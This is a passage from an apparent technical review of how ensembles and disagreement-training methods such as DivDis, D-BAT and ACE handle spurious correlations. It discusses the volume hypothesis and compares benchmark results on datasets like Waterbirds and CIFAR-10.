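For tiny problems, guess and check is a simpler way to sample networks that fit. It draws all the weights from the prior, tests the network on the training data and repeats until one fits. Each network that fits is an exact sample from the prior restricted to such networks. Comparing these networks with trained ones shows what gradient descent adds or leaves out.

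The volume hypothesis predicts that posterior samples and deep ensembles will generalise about equally well. The volume of a set of networks is the probability that a random draw lands in it. Under the hypothesis, networks that generalise well have far more volume than networks that fit the training data but generalise poorly, so gradient descent can find them without being specially biased towards them. A stronger version holds that training samples from the posterior. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) consider this version likely false for real networks. If it were true, a deep ensemble would already be a set of posterior samples, and HMC would only add more of them.

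Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker version more plausible, in which the chance that training ends in a particular low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume, but the choice of network within that region doesn't follow volume. To test the hypothesis, they trained an image network to do well on its training data and badly on a separate set of images. Near the end of training, it occupied less volume than a network trained normally, as the hypothesis predicts. They also estimated that a randomly drawn network has a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of behaving almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model. The chance of drawing a network that fits the same text equally well may be higher, because the method tends to underestimate volume and other networks may fit the text too, but guess and check is still clearly hopeless at this scale.

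Experiments on small networks gave conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues, who proposed the hypothesis in 2022, found that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein found in 2024 that it generalised worse, and attributed the earlier result to how those experiments set the starting weights and scaled the loss. They used at most 32 training examples, because the number of guesses needed grows quickly with each added example.

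### Width, depth and the amount of data

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that the answer can depend on the shape of the network. The paper studied matrix factorisation, a simplified problem in which a product of weight matrices must reproduce a hidden matrix from a few measurements. In its experiments, the hidden matrix had 25 entries and the learner received 15 measurements, which left ten directions undetermined. The hidden matrix had rank one, so all its rows were multiples of a single row.

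As the layers get wider, guess and check becomes no better than a random draw that ignores the data. The entries of the product behave more and more like independent Gaussian values, so matching the 15 measurements gives no information about the other ten directions. Gradient descent from small starting weights does recover the hidden matrix, as earlier work had proved for two layers without nonlinear units. In this case, random draws cover a wider range of the matrices that fit than gradient descent, which reaches only those close to the hidden matrix.

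Greater depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so nearly all the random draws that fit are close to the hidden matrix. Alexander and colleagues prove that the chance of a poor result falls at least as fast as one over the depth. Their proof assumes linear layers, a rank-one target and a prior that rescales the product. The theorem on width allows some nonlinear units but not ReLUs, so neither result settles the question for practical networks.

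Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, looked for an explanation in the size of the training set. They used small image networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either $+1$ or $-1$, so that volume becomes a count of weight settings. Counting them one by one is impossible. Their program instead flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate $g$ of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It accepts a move with probability

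$$\min\left(1, \frac{g(\text{old accuracies})}{g(\text{new accuracies})}\right),$$

and increases the estimate for the current combination after every step. Common combinations thus become less attractive, and the search moves on to rare ones. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, $g$ gives their relative volumes. The largest runs took more than three weeks.

For the basic network design, the table compares the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training examples with the average accuracy from gradient descent.

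| Training examples | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent's advantage shrank from 30 to 13.5 points on MNIST digits and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The trend was similar for a wider and a deeper network, except that the deeper network's gap on MNIST grew from 8 to 13 points between 300 and 600 examples. Pakman and colleagues suggest that this trend reconciles Peleg and Hein's result with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which used more data and found that networks that generalise at least as well as trained ones often occupy most of the volume.

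In these experiments, gradient descent reaches only a narrow subset of the networks that fit the training data. Even with 600 MNIST examples, the networks it finds are very rare among those that fit. Two networks that are each 75% accurate can differ on up to half of the test images, while two that are each 88.5% accurate can differ on at most 23%, so much of the extra variety among random draws is probably error.

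When the training set has a complete correlation, random draws from the posterior can miss the same feature that a deep ensemble misses. If networks that use the background take up most of the volume, most random draws will use it, however large the training set is.

### Sampling at lower cost

*Position* (2026) argues that the time for sampling in Bayesian deep learning has come. It lists two past obstacles: samplers often got stuck in regions of low probability, and many needed the full training set at every step. Small-batch samplers now need little enough computation to compete with deep ensembles. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) reports better predictions and uncertainty estimates from sampling than from ten-member ensembles and the usual Bayesian approximations. Its image classification experiment used ten chains of 25,000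 sampling steps each and kept every 250th network, or 1,000 in total, with only 25% more computation than training the ensemble.

Sampling 1,000 networks instead of ten would greatly improve the chance of finding a rare alternative if the samples were independent. If 1% of the posterior probability belongs to networks that use the animal, ten independent samples include one about 10% of the time, and 1,000 almost always do. But successive networks in a chain are not independent. If every network in a chain uses the same feature as the first, 1,000 samples are no more likely than ten to include a network that uses the animal.

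The evidence is mixed on whether chains switch between functions that rely on different features. In the HMC study, one chain produced nearly the same range of predictions as three, but only on ordinary test images, where different features usually lead to the same label. Juneja and colleagues found that language models with different shortcuts occupy separate low-loss regions, so a chain would have to cross the higher loss between them to switch.

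## How can training push members to disagree off the training distribution?

Chance largely determines whether independent training runs or posterior samples include a network that uses a neglected feature. The loss in disagreement training directly rewards members that fit the labelled data but give different answers on unlabelled inputs. In the cows and camels example, these inputs could be new photographs, some of them showing cows on sand. An animal classifier and a background classifier would disagree on those. Someone then labels a few of the new photographs and keeps the member that does best on them.

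The unlabelled inputs also narrow the search. Lee and colleagues treat two functions as the same if they give the same answer on every unlabelled input. This leaves a finite number of alternatives, even if infinitely many functions fit the training data.

### A task with two empty quadrants

Lee and colleagues illustrate the idea with points in a square divided into four quadrants. Training points in the upper left are labeled 0 and those in the lower right are labeled 1. The other two quadrants contain no training points.

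The x-classifier, which outputs 1 to the right of the vertical axis, fits the training data. So does the y-classifier, which outputs 1 below the horizontal axis. The two disagree everywhere in the two quadrants that contain no training data. Any other straight line through the centre and these empty quadrants also fits, including the diagonal, which ordinary training tends to find.

In this task, the x-classifier is correct, and the unlabelled points cover all four quadrants evenly. The y-classifier is therefore right on 50% of them, and the diagonal classifier is right on 75%. Lee and colleagues trained a network to produce two predictions for each point. The two were similar at first but later relied on different coordinates. One label was then enough to choose between them.

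### Training heads to be statistically independent

Their method, DivDis, uses a single network with several output layers, called heads, on top of shared layers. Each head serves as an ensemble member. For each pair of heads $f_i$ and $f_j$, the loss includes the mutual information between their outputs on the unlabelled inputs:

$$I(f_i, f_j) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}.$$

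Here $p(a,b)$ is how often head $i$ outputs $a$ while head $j$ outputs $b$, and $p_i(a)$ and $p_j(b)$ are how often each head gives those outputs on its own. The result is zero if one head's output gives no information about the other's. This differs from the mutual information that measures an ensemble's disagreement on a single input, where a higher value means more disagreement.

The full loss is

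$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, p).$$

The first term makes every head fit the labelled data. The optional last term keeps the overall proportions of each head's predicted labels close to an expected distribution $p$, such as the training set's. Without it, a head could output "cow" for every unlabelled photograph, because a constant output is statistically independent of any other head's output.

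Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because a function and its exact opposite use the same features. The output of one determines the output of the other, so with two equally common labels, their mutual information is 0.69, the highest possible value and the same as for two identical heads.

To choose a head, DivDis ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, requests labels for the top few and keeps the head that is most accurate on them. A single model's uncertainty is a weaker guide to which inputs to label. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model that has learned a spurious feature can be confidently wrong, so labelling the inputs it is least certain about can miss the ones that would expose the mistake.

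Lee and colleagues also describe labelling randomly chosen inputs, which takes more labels but can be done in advance. A third option needs no new labels. A person looks at heat maps of the image regions each head relies on and picks the head that relies on the right regions.

### Waterbirds with complete correlation

The main test of DivDis on images uses Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the original training set, about 95% of the birds appear on their usual background. Lee and colleagues removed the exceptions, so bird and background always matched in training. The unlabelled images included all four combinations of bird and background. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination a classifier handles worst.

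| Two members trained by | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, better member chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| Penalty on similar gradients | 33.4% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

DivDis and the ordinary ensemble each used 16 labels to choose one member, following the same procedure. The labels hardly helped the ordinary ensemble, which suggests that neither of its members relied mainly on the bird. However, DivDis also trained on unlabelled images from the test conditions, which the ordinary ensemble never saw, so the comparison does not separate the effect of those images from that of the disagreement loss.

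DivDis also did better with four labels than two alternatives did with 128. One alternative added the newly labelled images to the training set, and the other used them to retrain the last layer of a standard network.

Lee and colleagues made similar datasets from celebrity photographs and sentence pairs, and compared the worst-group accuracy of DivDis with that of a single standard network.

| What the label describes | Spurious feature | Standard network | DivDis |
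|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | Background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| Slightly open mouth | Lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| Attractiveness | Smile | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | Words such as "never" | 22.8% | 71.5% |

On the birds, the standard network scored 7.0%, far below the ordinary ensemble's 34.8% in the other comparison. Both did worse than random guessing, which would score 50%.

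DivDis was tested on Shah and colleagues' images, which join a digit to a car or truck. When the digits no longer matched the vehicles, it classified over 75% of the vehicles correctly, while standard training and two methods for reducing reliance on spurious features did no better than chance. A score near 75% doesn't prove that a head relied only on the vehicle, because a network that gave both parts equal weight would score about the same. Heat maps for one randomly chosen image do suggest that one head focused on the digit and the other on the vehicle.

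The benefit was smaller in a test on chest X-rays. Many training images of patients with a collapsed lung show a drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. For patients without a drain, the chance that the classifier ranked a sick patient above a healthy one rose from 71.7% to 73.7%.

### Training each model to contradict the earlier ones

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It uses separate networks and trains them in turn. The first learns from the labelled data in the usual way. The second must fit the same data, but its loss also includes a penalty for agreeing with the first on each unlabelled input:

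$$A = -\ln\left(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\right),$$

where $p_1(0)$ is the probability that the first network gives to label 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the networks disagree if each draws its label at random from its own prediction. Suppose the first network gives a cow on sand a 10% probability of being a cow. If the second also outputs 10%, the penalty is 1.71, and if it outputs 90%, the penalty is 0.20. A weight $\alpha$ sets how much this penalty counts relative to errors on the labelled data.

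Pagliardini and colleagues derive D-BAT from an upper limit on the first network's error. If the true function fits the training data, the first network's error rate on the unlabelled inputs is at most its rate of disagreement with the fitting function that disagrees with it most. D-BAT tries to find that function by gradient descent, so it does not guarantee a limit. Rejectron, the abstaining algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, searches for the same function exactly.

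They also prove, in a simple case, that training a second network to contradict the first makes it use a new feature. Suppose colour and shape are binary features that always equal the label in training, and the first network uses only colour. The unlabelled inputs are the two combinations in which colour and shape differ.

| Colour | Shape | First network | Second network | Reason for the second network's output |
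|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Training label |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Training label |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Must contradict the first |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Must contradict the first |

The second network's output equals the shape in every row. The proof requires unlabelled inputs in which the two features conflict.

With only two labels, a third model cannot contradict both of the first two where they confidently disagree. Its penalty for agreeing with them is lowest when it gives each label a probability of 50%, so the loss pushes it towards uncertainty on these inputs instead of towards using another feature.

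### D-BAT's main results

Pagliardini and colleagues tested pairs of networks on six datasets and kept the network in each pair that was more accurate on labelled validation images. In the first three datasets, the correlation was complete in the training data. The unlabelled images came either from the test conditions or from a different source.

| Dataset | Standard | D-BAT, unlabelled images from test conditions | Standard | D-BAT, unlabelled images from elsewhere |
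|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with matching colours | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| Digit joined to clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| Digit joined to a vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds, original version | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Everyday objects in different visual styles | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Tumours in images from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 88.8% |

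The standard network's accuracy on coloured digits differs between the two settings because the second used only five of the ten digits. In the second setting for vehicles, the unlabelled images joined digits to animals and other objects but never to cars or trucks, and most of the gain disappeared. The method also helped on the tumour images, where nobody had planted a spurious feature. DivDis scored 90.4% on a version of the tumour task, while the best of five other methods that use unlabelled images scored 86.7%.

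D-BAT also made ensembles less confident on unfamiliar images. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and used the other five classes as unlabelled data. They then tested the ensembles on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Many of the deep ensemble's top predictions had a probability above 90%, while most of the D-BAT ensemble's were below 70%. Accuracy on the original five classes fell slightly, from 92% to 91.2%.

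### Independence and contradiction can favour different classifiers

In the two-quadrant task, the choice of unlabelled data changes which pair each method favours. The figures follow from the task's geometry, assuming points are spread evenly over the quadrants.

| Pair of classifiers | Disagreement, all quadrants | Mutual information, all quadrants | Disagreement, empty quadrants only | Mutual information, empty quadrants only |
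|---|---|---|---|---|
| x-classifier twice | 0% | 0.69 | 0% | 0.69 |
| x-classifier and diagonal | 25% | 0.13 | 50% | 0 |
| x-classifier and y-classifier | 50% | 0 | 100% | 0.69 |

If the unlabelled points cover all four quadrants, the predictions of the x-classifier and the y-classifier are independent, which is what DivDis rewards. If the points come only from the quadrants without training data, these two classifiers always disagree. DivDis, which minimises mutual information, then favours pairing the x-classifier with the diagonal classifier, while D-BAT favours pairing it with the y-classifier.

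Pagliardini and colleagues used this second case to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity. They presented the case as the setup of Lee and colleagues' experiment, but the unlabelled points in that experiment covered all four quadrants. The objection is still valid when the unlabelled data contain only ambiguous inputs.

D-BAT has the opposite problem when the unlabelled data include familiar inputs. In the two training quadrants, every classifier that fits must give the same answers, but D-BAT penalises this agreement too. If $\alpha$ is too large, this penalty may make the second network misclassify familiar inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ from 1 down to 0.000001, and found that smaller ones worked better when the unlabelled data resembled the training data.

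D-BAT also depends on what the first network learns. If the first network learns the diagonal, a flexible second network can reduce the penalty by outputting the opposite of the diagonal throughout the empty quadrants, without matching either coordinate. Simplicity bias helps D-BAT because a first network that uses only the simplest feature leaves the other feature for the second network.

Training both networks at once would keep the second from depending on the first, but Pagliardini and colleagues found joint training unstable. It also tended to produce more complex classifiers and could miss the simplest one, which may be correct.

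### Penalising similar gradients

An earlier method needs no unlabelled inputs. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, compare classifiers by their input gradients, which describe how the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. For classifiers $g_1$ and $g_2$, they penalise

$$\nabla_h g_1(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_2(h)$$

at every training example, where $h$ is the input or its representation in layers that the classifiers share, and $g$ is the score of the top label. The training labels fix the classifiers' answers at the examples themselves. Different gradients make the answers diverge as inputs move away from those examples.

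In the two-quadrant task, a linear classifier with the score $ax - by$ has the gradient $(a, -b)$. The x-classifier has the gradient $(1, 0)$ and the y-classifier has $(0, -1)$, so their dot product is 0. Two copies of either one have a dot product of 1. The penalty therefore favours pairing the x-classifier with the y-classifier, and it needs no points from the empty quadrants to do so.

Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a digit from MNIST, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. In training, any one of the four was enough to predict the label. In each test set, only one picture predicted the label and the other three were randomised. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection.

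| Collection | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 models with different seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 models with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 models with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained with only that picture predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

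Teney and colleagues trained 32 models with different seeds in the ordinary way, repeated this five times, and found that every model relied on the digit alone. When they added the penalty, each of the four pictures was used by some models in every set of 32. Even the best of these models were less accurate than the same design was when only one picture was predictive.

The gains on more realistic images were smaller. In one dataset, the training photographs show activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and the test photographs show them elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. The penalty raised the accuracy of the best of 64 models from 64.9% to 67.1%, and that of the whole ensemble from 63.1% to 66.1%. Teney and colleagues picked the best model using the test labels, so its accuracy shows how good a model the collection contains, but a user without those labels would need another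 way to find it.

Two classifiers can have unrelated gradients and still use the same feature, for example by looking at different pixels of the same digit. When Pagliardini and colleagues tried the input-gradient penalty with two classifiers on images of paired digits, it either failed to capture the harder digit or reduced accuracy. Lee and colleagues' result of 33.4% on Waterbirds also came from only two members. These tests were demanding, because Teney and colleagues had recommended much larger collections. But when Lee and colleagues tried 8 and 16 models on collages with twice the resolution, the models used only the digit. Lee and colleagues suggest that the penalty becomes less effective as the number of pixels grows.

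### Disagreeing only on selected inputs

DivDis and D-BAT make implicit assumptions about the mix rate, the share of unlabelled target inputs on which the candidate concepts disagree. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proves that the correct pair of concepts minimises D-BAT's loss on the unlabelled inputs only if the mix rate is 100%. For DivDis, the two concepts must be statistically independent, which means a mix rate of 50% if both labels are equally common for each concept.

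Suppose that only 10% of the unlabelled photographs show a cow or camel on the other animal's usual background, and that the two animals are equally common both in these photographs and in the rest. The correct animal and background classifiers then have a mutual information of 0.37 nats. DivDis could reduce the mutual information between its heads to zero by making them disagree on photographs whose label is clear.

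ACE, the method that Daniels and colleagues propose, asks the user for a lower limit on the mix rate instead. It makes the heads disagree only on that share of the inputs, and it chooses the inputs on which they are already most likely to disagree. For two heads, each training step works as follows:

1. For every unlabelled input, compute the probability that the first head outputs 1 and the second 0, and the probability of the reverse.
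2. For each of these two patterns, select the $k$ inputs with the highest probability.
3. Train the heads to output the selected pattern on those inputs, and train both to output the correct labels on the labelled data.

Suppose the heads give these probabilities of "cow" for four photographs, and $k = 1$:

| Photograph | First head | Second head | First "cow", second "camel" | First "camel", second "cow" |
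|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | **42%** | 12% |
| B | 90% | 95% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| C | 40% | 45% | 22% | 27% |
| D | 20% | 50% | 10% | **40%** |

ACE selects A for the first pattern and D for the second. On A, it trains the first head towards "cow" and the second towards "camel", and on D it does the reverse. It applies no disagreement loss to B or C in this step. With 64 unlabelled images per step, it would select 16 images for each pattern if the lower limit were 50%, and three if it were 10%. The limit starts at zero and rises gradually during training.

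The procedure amplifies small differences between the heads. In the two-quadrant task, both heads may start with boundaries close to the diagonal, at slightly different angles. The heads first disagree on points between these boundaries, and training on those points pushes the boundaries further apart. Daniels and colleagues used a version of the task with a tight cluster of points in each quadrant. Because ACE trains the heads to be confident, it tends to move their boundaries out of the clusters and into the gaps between them. DivDis does not require this confidence, since two heads that output 50% for every unlabelled input would also have zero mutual information.

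The correct pair of concepts has zero loss under ACE as long as the user's limits don't exceed the true frequencies of the two patterns, but this doesn't guarantee that training finds the pair. The correct concepts also have zero loss in ordinary training without a disagreement loss, because they fit the labelled data.

### ACE's benchmarks

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets with complete correlation: the clustered quadrants, digits joined to clothing, digits joined to vehicles, Waterbirds, celebrity photographs and pairs of sentences. They varied the mix rate from 10% to 100% and measured how well the two heads matched the two concepts, using test labels to pair each head with a concept.

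On average, DivDis did best at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%, as the proofs suggest. With a limit of 10%, ACE did better than the others at a mix rate of 10% but lost accuracy as the rate rose. With a limit of 50%, it did best at mix rates of 50% or more and poorly at lower rates. So ACE still needs a reasonable estimate of the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying many limits and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably raise the loss on held-out data. This worked well on synthetic images and moderately well on real ones, but they used the true mix rates and test results to decide what counted as noticeable.

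They also tested the original Waterbirds dataset, where the correlation is incomplete. The table gives the best match to each concept, so it measures whether a pair of heads covers both features.

| Method | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
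| ACE, limit of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, limit of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

DivDis recognised birds almost as well as ACE, but ACE was far better at producing a second head that recognised backgrounds. ACE's advantage is small for someone who only wants the bird classifier, but it matters when they don't know in advance which concept is correct and so need both heads.

D-BAT's 60.2% is well below the 88.7% that Pagliardini and colleagues reported on the same dataset. They chose $\alpha = 0.0001$ using labelled validation images from the test conditions. Daniels and colleagues tuned without such labels, used 0.15, and trained for far fewer passes through the data. In their experiments, D-BAT's accuracy on birds rose to 89.6% when the first network learned from background labels. This supports the explanation that D-BAT does poorly when its first network mixes two features.

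Researchers disagree about how to tune these methods without test labels. Lee and colleagues found that DivDis settings that gave high accuracy on held-out training data also gave high worst-group accuracy. Daniels and colleagues reply that choosing settings by held-out accuracy should fail when the spurious feature is completely correlated with the label, since a classifier that uses only that feature also has perfect accuracy on the held-out data. They instead add the loss on labelled data to the disagreement loss on unlabelled data, and report that for ACE this total predicts test accuracy almost perfectly.

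Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who co-wrote the ACE paper, work at Aligned AI, which partly funded the study. The paper describes the algorithm as "patent pending". The comparisons therefore come from researchers with a commercial interest in the method, which makes replication by others more valuable.

### Doing without separate unlabelled data

Collecting unlabelled inputs in which the features conflict can be difficult, especially for large datasets that cover almost everything. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, instead make members disagree on hard training examples. They multiply D-BAT's penalty on example $n$ by

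$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}},$$

where $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's loss on that example and $\bar\ell$ is its average loss on the current batch. Early in training, when the average loss might be 2, an example with twice the average loss gets a weight of 1. Once the average has fallen to 0.5, such an example gets a weight of 4. The pressure to disagree thus grows as the ensemble becomes more reliable, and always falls mainly on the examples that it finds hardest.

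To save computation, Rubinstein and colleagues compared only one random pair of members at each step and trained only the last two layers of a pretrained network. This let them train ensembles of up to 50 members on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, the average prediction of 50 members was right 50.6% of the time, compared with 38.8% for an ordinary ensemble, also trained only in its last two layers, and 42.5% for one whose members had different training settings.

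But the best individual member was only about as good as the best member of the ordinary ensembles. The improvement came from combining predictions, so it isn't evidence that any member learned a more robust feature.

Stronger pressure to disagree can also make disagreement less informative, because members start to disagree on ordinary images too. The five-member ensemble that best recognised corrupted images gave five different labels to practically every image, and its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell to 1%. Its disagreement scores were slightly higher for corrupted images, so it could still detect them. Another version, which best recognised images of unfamiliar objects, kept 82.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for the ordinary ensemble.

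When the correlation is complete, hard training examples are also a poor substitute for examples with conflicting features, because no training example shows a cow on sand.

In a 2026 successor, *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues blur satellite training images to create inputs for disagreement. They use spiking neural networks, whose units communicate through brief pulses. The method freezes a trained network, attaches five small heads, and trains the heads to be correct on the clear images and to disagree on the blurred copies. They chose blur because it preserves the rough layout of a scene while making independently trained networks disagree much more. In a test with five such networks, strong blur raised mutual information, which measures their disagreement, from 0.023 to 0.288.

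An ensemble trained with the disagreement loss, with five heads on each of three frozen networks of one design, was less confident on a random image from an unfamiliar dataset than on a random image from a familiar one 97.1% of the time. The same heads trained without the loss were less confident on the unfamiliar image 95.1% of the time, and a deep ensemble of five full networks 94.8% of the time. For a second network design, the improvement over both was less than one percentage point.

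These experiments measure how well the ensemble detects unfamiliar images, not whether the heads use different features. A blurred photograph of a cow on grass still shows a cow on grass, so a classifier of animals and a classifier of backgrounds would still tend to agree on it. The loss therefore does little to make one head use the animal and another the background.

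## When does disagreement training miss the function that matters?

Disagreement training rewards the correct function only if the features conflict often enough in the unlabelled inputs, and even then training may not find it. Benoit and colleagues proved that a diverse set of hypotheses can contain none better than chance. They also tested how changes in the data and the network affect DivDis and D-BAT, assuming that the user always picks the best hypothesis. A low score therefore means that training didn't find a good one.

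### Each method has its own best mix rate

Benoit and colleagues analyse the two-quadrant task, in which the x-classifier is correct but the y-classifier also fits the training data. They allow only straight boundaries through the centre and assume that the first network has learned the y-classifier. They then work out what the second network learns at different mix rates. To make DivDis comparable with D-BAT, they train its two classifiers one after the other, as D-BAT does.

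At a mix rate of 100%, every unlabelled point lies in a quadrant without training data. Only the x-classifier both fits the training data and contradicts the first network on all these points, so D-BAT learns the correct rule. DivDis learns the diagonal, which agrees with the first network on half of the points.

At a mix rate of 50%, the unlabelled points fill all four quadrants evenly, and DivDis learns the correct rule instead. D-BAT now also penalises agreement in the two training quadrants. Only the exact opposite of the y-classifier avoids this penalty, and it mislabels every training point.

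For a mix rate $m$ between 50% and 100%, DivDis's boundary tilts away from the correct vertical one by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\tan\theta = \frac{2m-1}{m}.$$

The table gives the second classifier's accuracy over all four quadrants, which follows from the geometry.

| Mix rate | Tilt of DivDis's boundary | DivDis | D-BAT, in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45° | 75% | 100% |
| 75% | 34° | 83% | 50% |
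| 50% | 0° | 100% | 50% |

D-BAT's sudden drop to 50% comes from an idealisation in the proof, which treats the classifiers as completely confident, so that agreeing on a single point makes the penalty infinite. The proof also requires the loss from training errors to stay finite, but the usual cross-entropy loss becomes infinite when a completely confident classifier is wrong. In the experiments, D-BAT's boundary turned gradually towards the opposite of the y-classifier as the mix rate fell. When Benoit and colleagues replaced the straight boundaries with a small neural network, D-BAT misclassified training points at mix rates of 75% and 50%, while DivDis did not.

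They found the same pattern on images that join a digit to a car or truck. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 100% and DivDis at 50%, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other rates. Choosing the best penalty weight for each mix rate did not remove the pattern. As the mix rate approached zero, both methods fell to chance because the unlabelled images no longer distinguished the two features.

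The effect was much smaller on celebrity photographs, where the label was hair colour and the spurious feature was gender. Lowering the mix rate from 100% to 50% reduced D-BAT's accuracy from 84.6% to 82.8% and raised the accuracy of the sequential version of DivDis from 84.8% to 86.1%. Both changes were in the predicted directions, but DivDis did at least as well as D-BAT at both rates.

### The network determines which alternatives training finds

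A set of diverse but useless hypotheses is mathematically possible, so Benoit and colleagues checked whether real training produces arbitrary labellings. They labelled images with a hypothesis that D-BAT or DivDis had found, trained two new networks on those labels, and measured how often the two agreed on further images. High agreement indicates that such networks learn the labelling easily. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, agreement was 82% for D-BAT's hypotheses and 81% for DivDis's, compared with 83% for the true labels and 63% when the labels outside the original training set were random. The hypotheses were therefore not arbitrary, but they classified only 60% (D-BAT) and 57% (DivDis) of the test images correctly.

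Pretraining can change which regular functions training finds. On Waterbirds with complete correlation, a ResNet50 image network trained from scratch reached a worst-group accuracy of 15.0% with D-BAT and 25.0% with DivDis. When it started from weights trained on ImageNet, it reached 67.7% and 70.5%. (Lee and colleagues' higher figure for DivDis, 82.4%, came from a different build of the dataset.)

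Benoit and colleagues compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. The table shows the best two for each method, along with the accuracy of the same networks after standard training. "Objects" is the dataset of everyday objects in different visual styles.

| Dataset and method | Best network, standard | Best network, with the method | Second best, standard | Second best, with the method |
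|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, D-BAT | 30.1% | 67.7% | 33.1% | 57.2% |
| Waterbirds, DivDis | 30.1% | 70.5% | 35.6% | 49.4% |
| Objects, D-BAT | 75.9% | 79.2% | 61.2% | 61.9% |
| Objects, DivDis | 75.9% | 70.7% | 58.3% | 55.9% |

The best network beats the second-best by about 10 to 21 points. On the objects, most of the gap already exists after standard training, so it is weak evidence about disagreement training. On Waterbirds, the networks are about equally bad after standard training and differ only after disagreement training, so a user could not have picked the best one from its earlier accuracy. ImageNet accuracy was not a reliable guide either. A vision transformer with supervised pretraining was the best network for the objects, but on Waterbirds DivDis lowered its accuracy from 33.1% to 22.7%.

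### New unlabelled data can reverse the ranking

The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues showed this with D-BAT on CIFAR-10, using ResNet18 and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network with only fully connected layers. The correct rule split the ten classes into two groups of five. They also built one shortcut that MLPs learn more readily than the correct rule and another that ResNet18 learns more readily. All three rules agreed on the label of every training image. They kept the training set fixed and varied the unlabelled images, and the test images always followed the same pattern as the unlabelled ones.

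| Unlabelled images | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's shortcut is always wrong, ResNet18's is right half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's shortcut is always wrong, the MLP's is right half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

In the first row, the first MLP learns its shortcut, which is wrong on every unlabelled image. Because there are only two labels, a second MLP that contradicts it everywhere must be right. The first ResNet18 learns the other shortcut, which is right on half of the images, so a second ResNet18 that contradicts it everywhere is wrong on that half. The second row shows the same pattern with the MLPs and ResNet18s swapped.

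Benoit and colleagues designed the example to exploit this weakness, so it shows that the ranking can reverse but doesn't measure how often that happens. The reversal was milder when a vision transformer replaced the MLP. In the first case, the transformer scored 76.4% and ResNet18 scored 58.1%. In the second, the transformer scored 68.1% and ResNet18 scored 79.0%.

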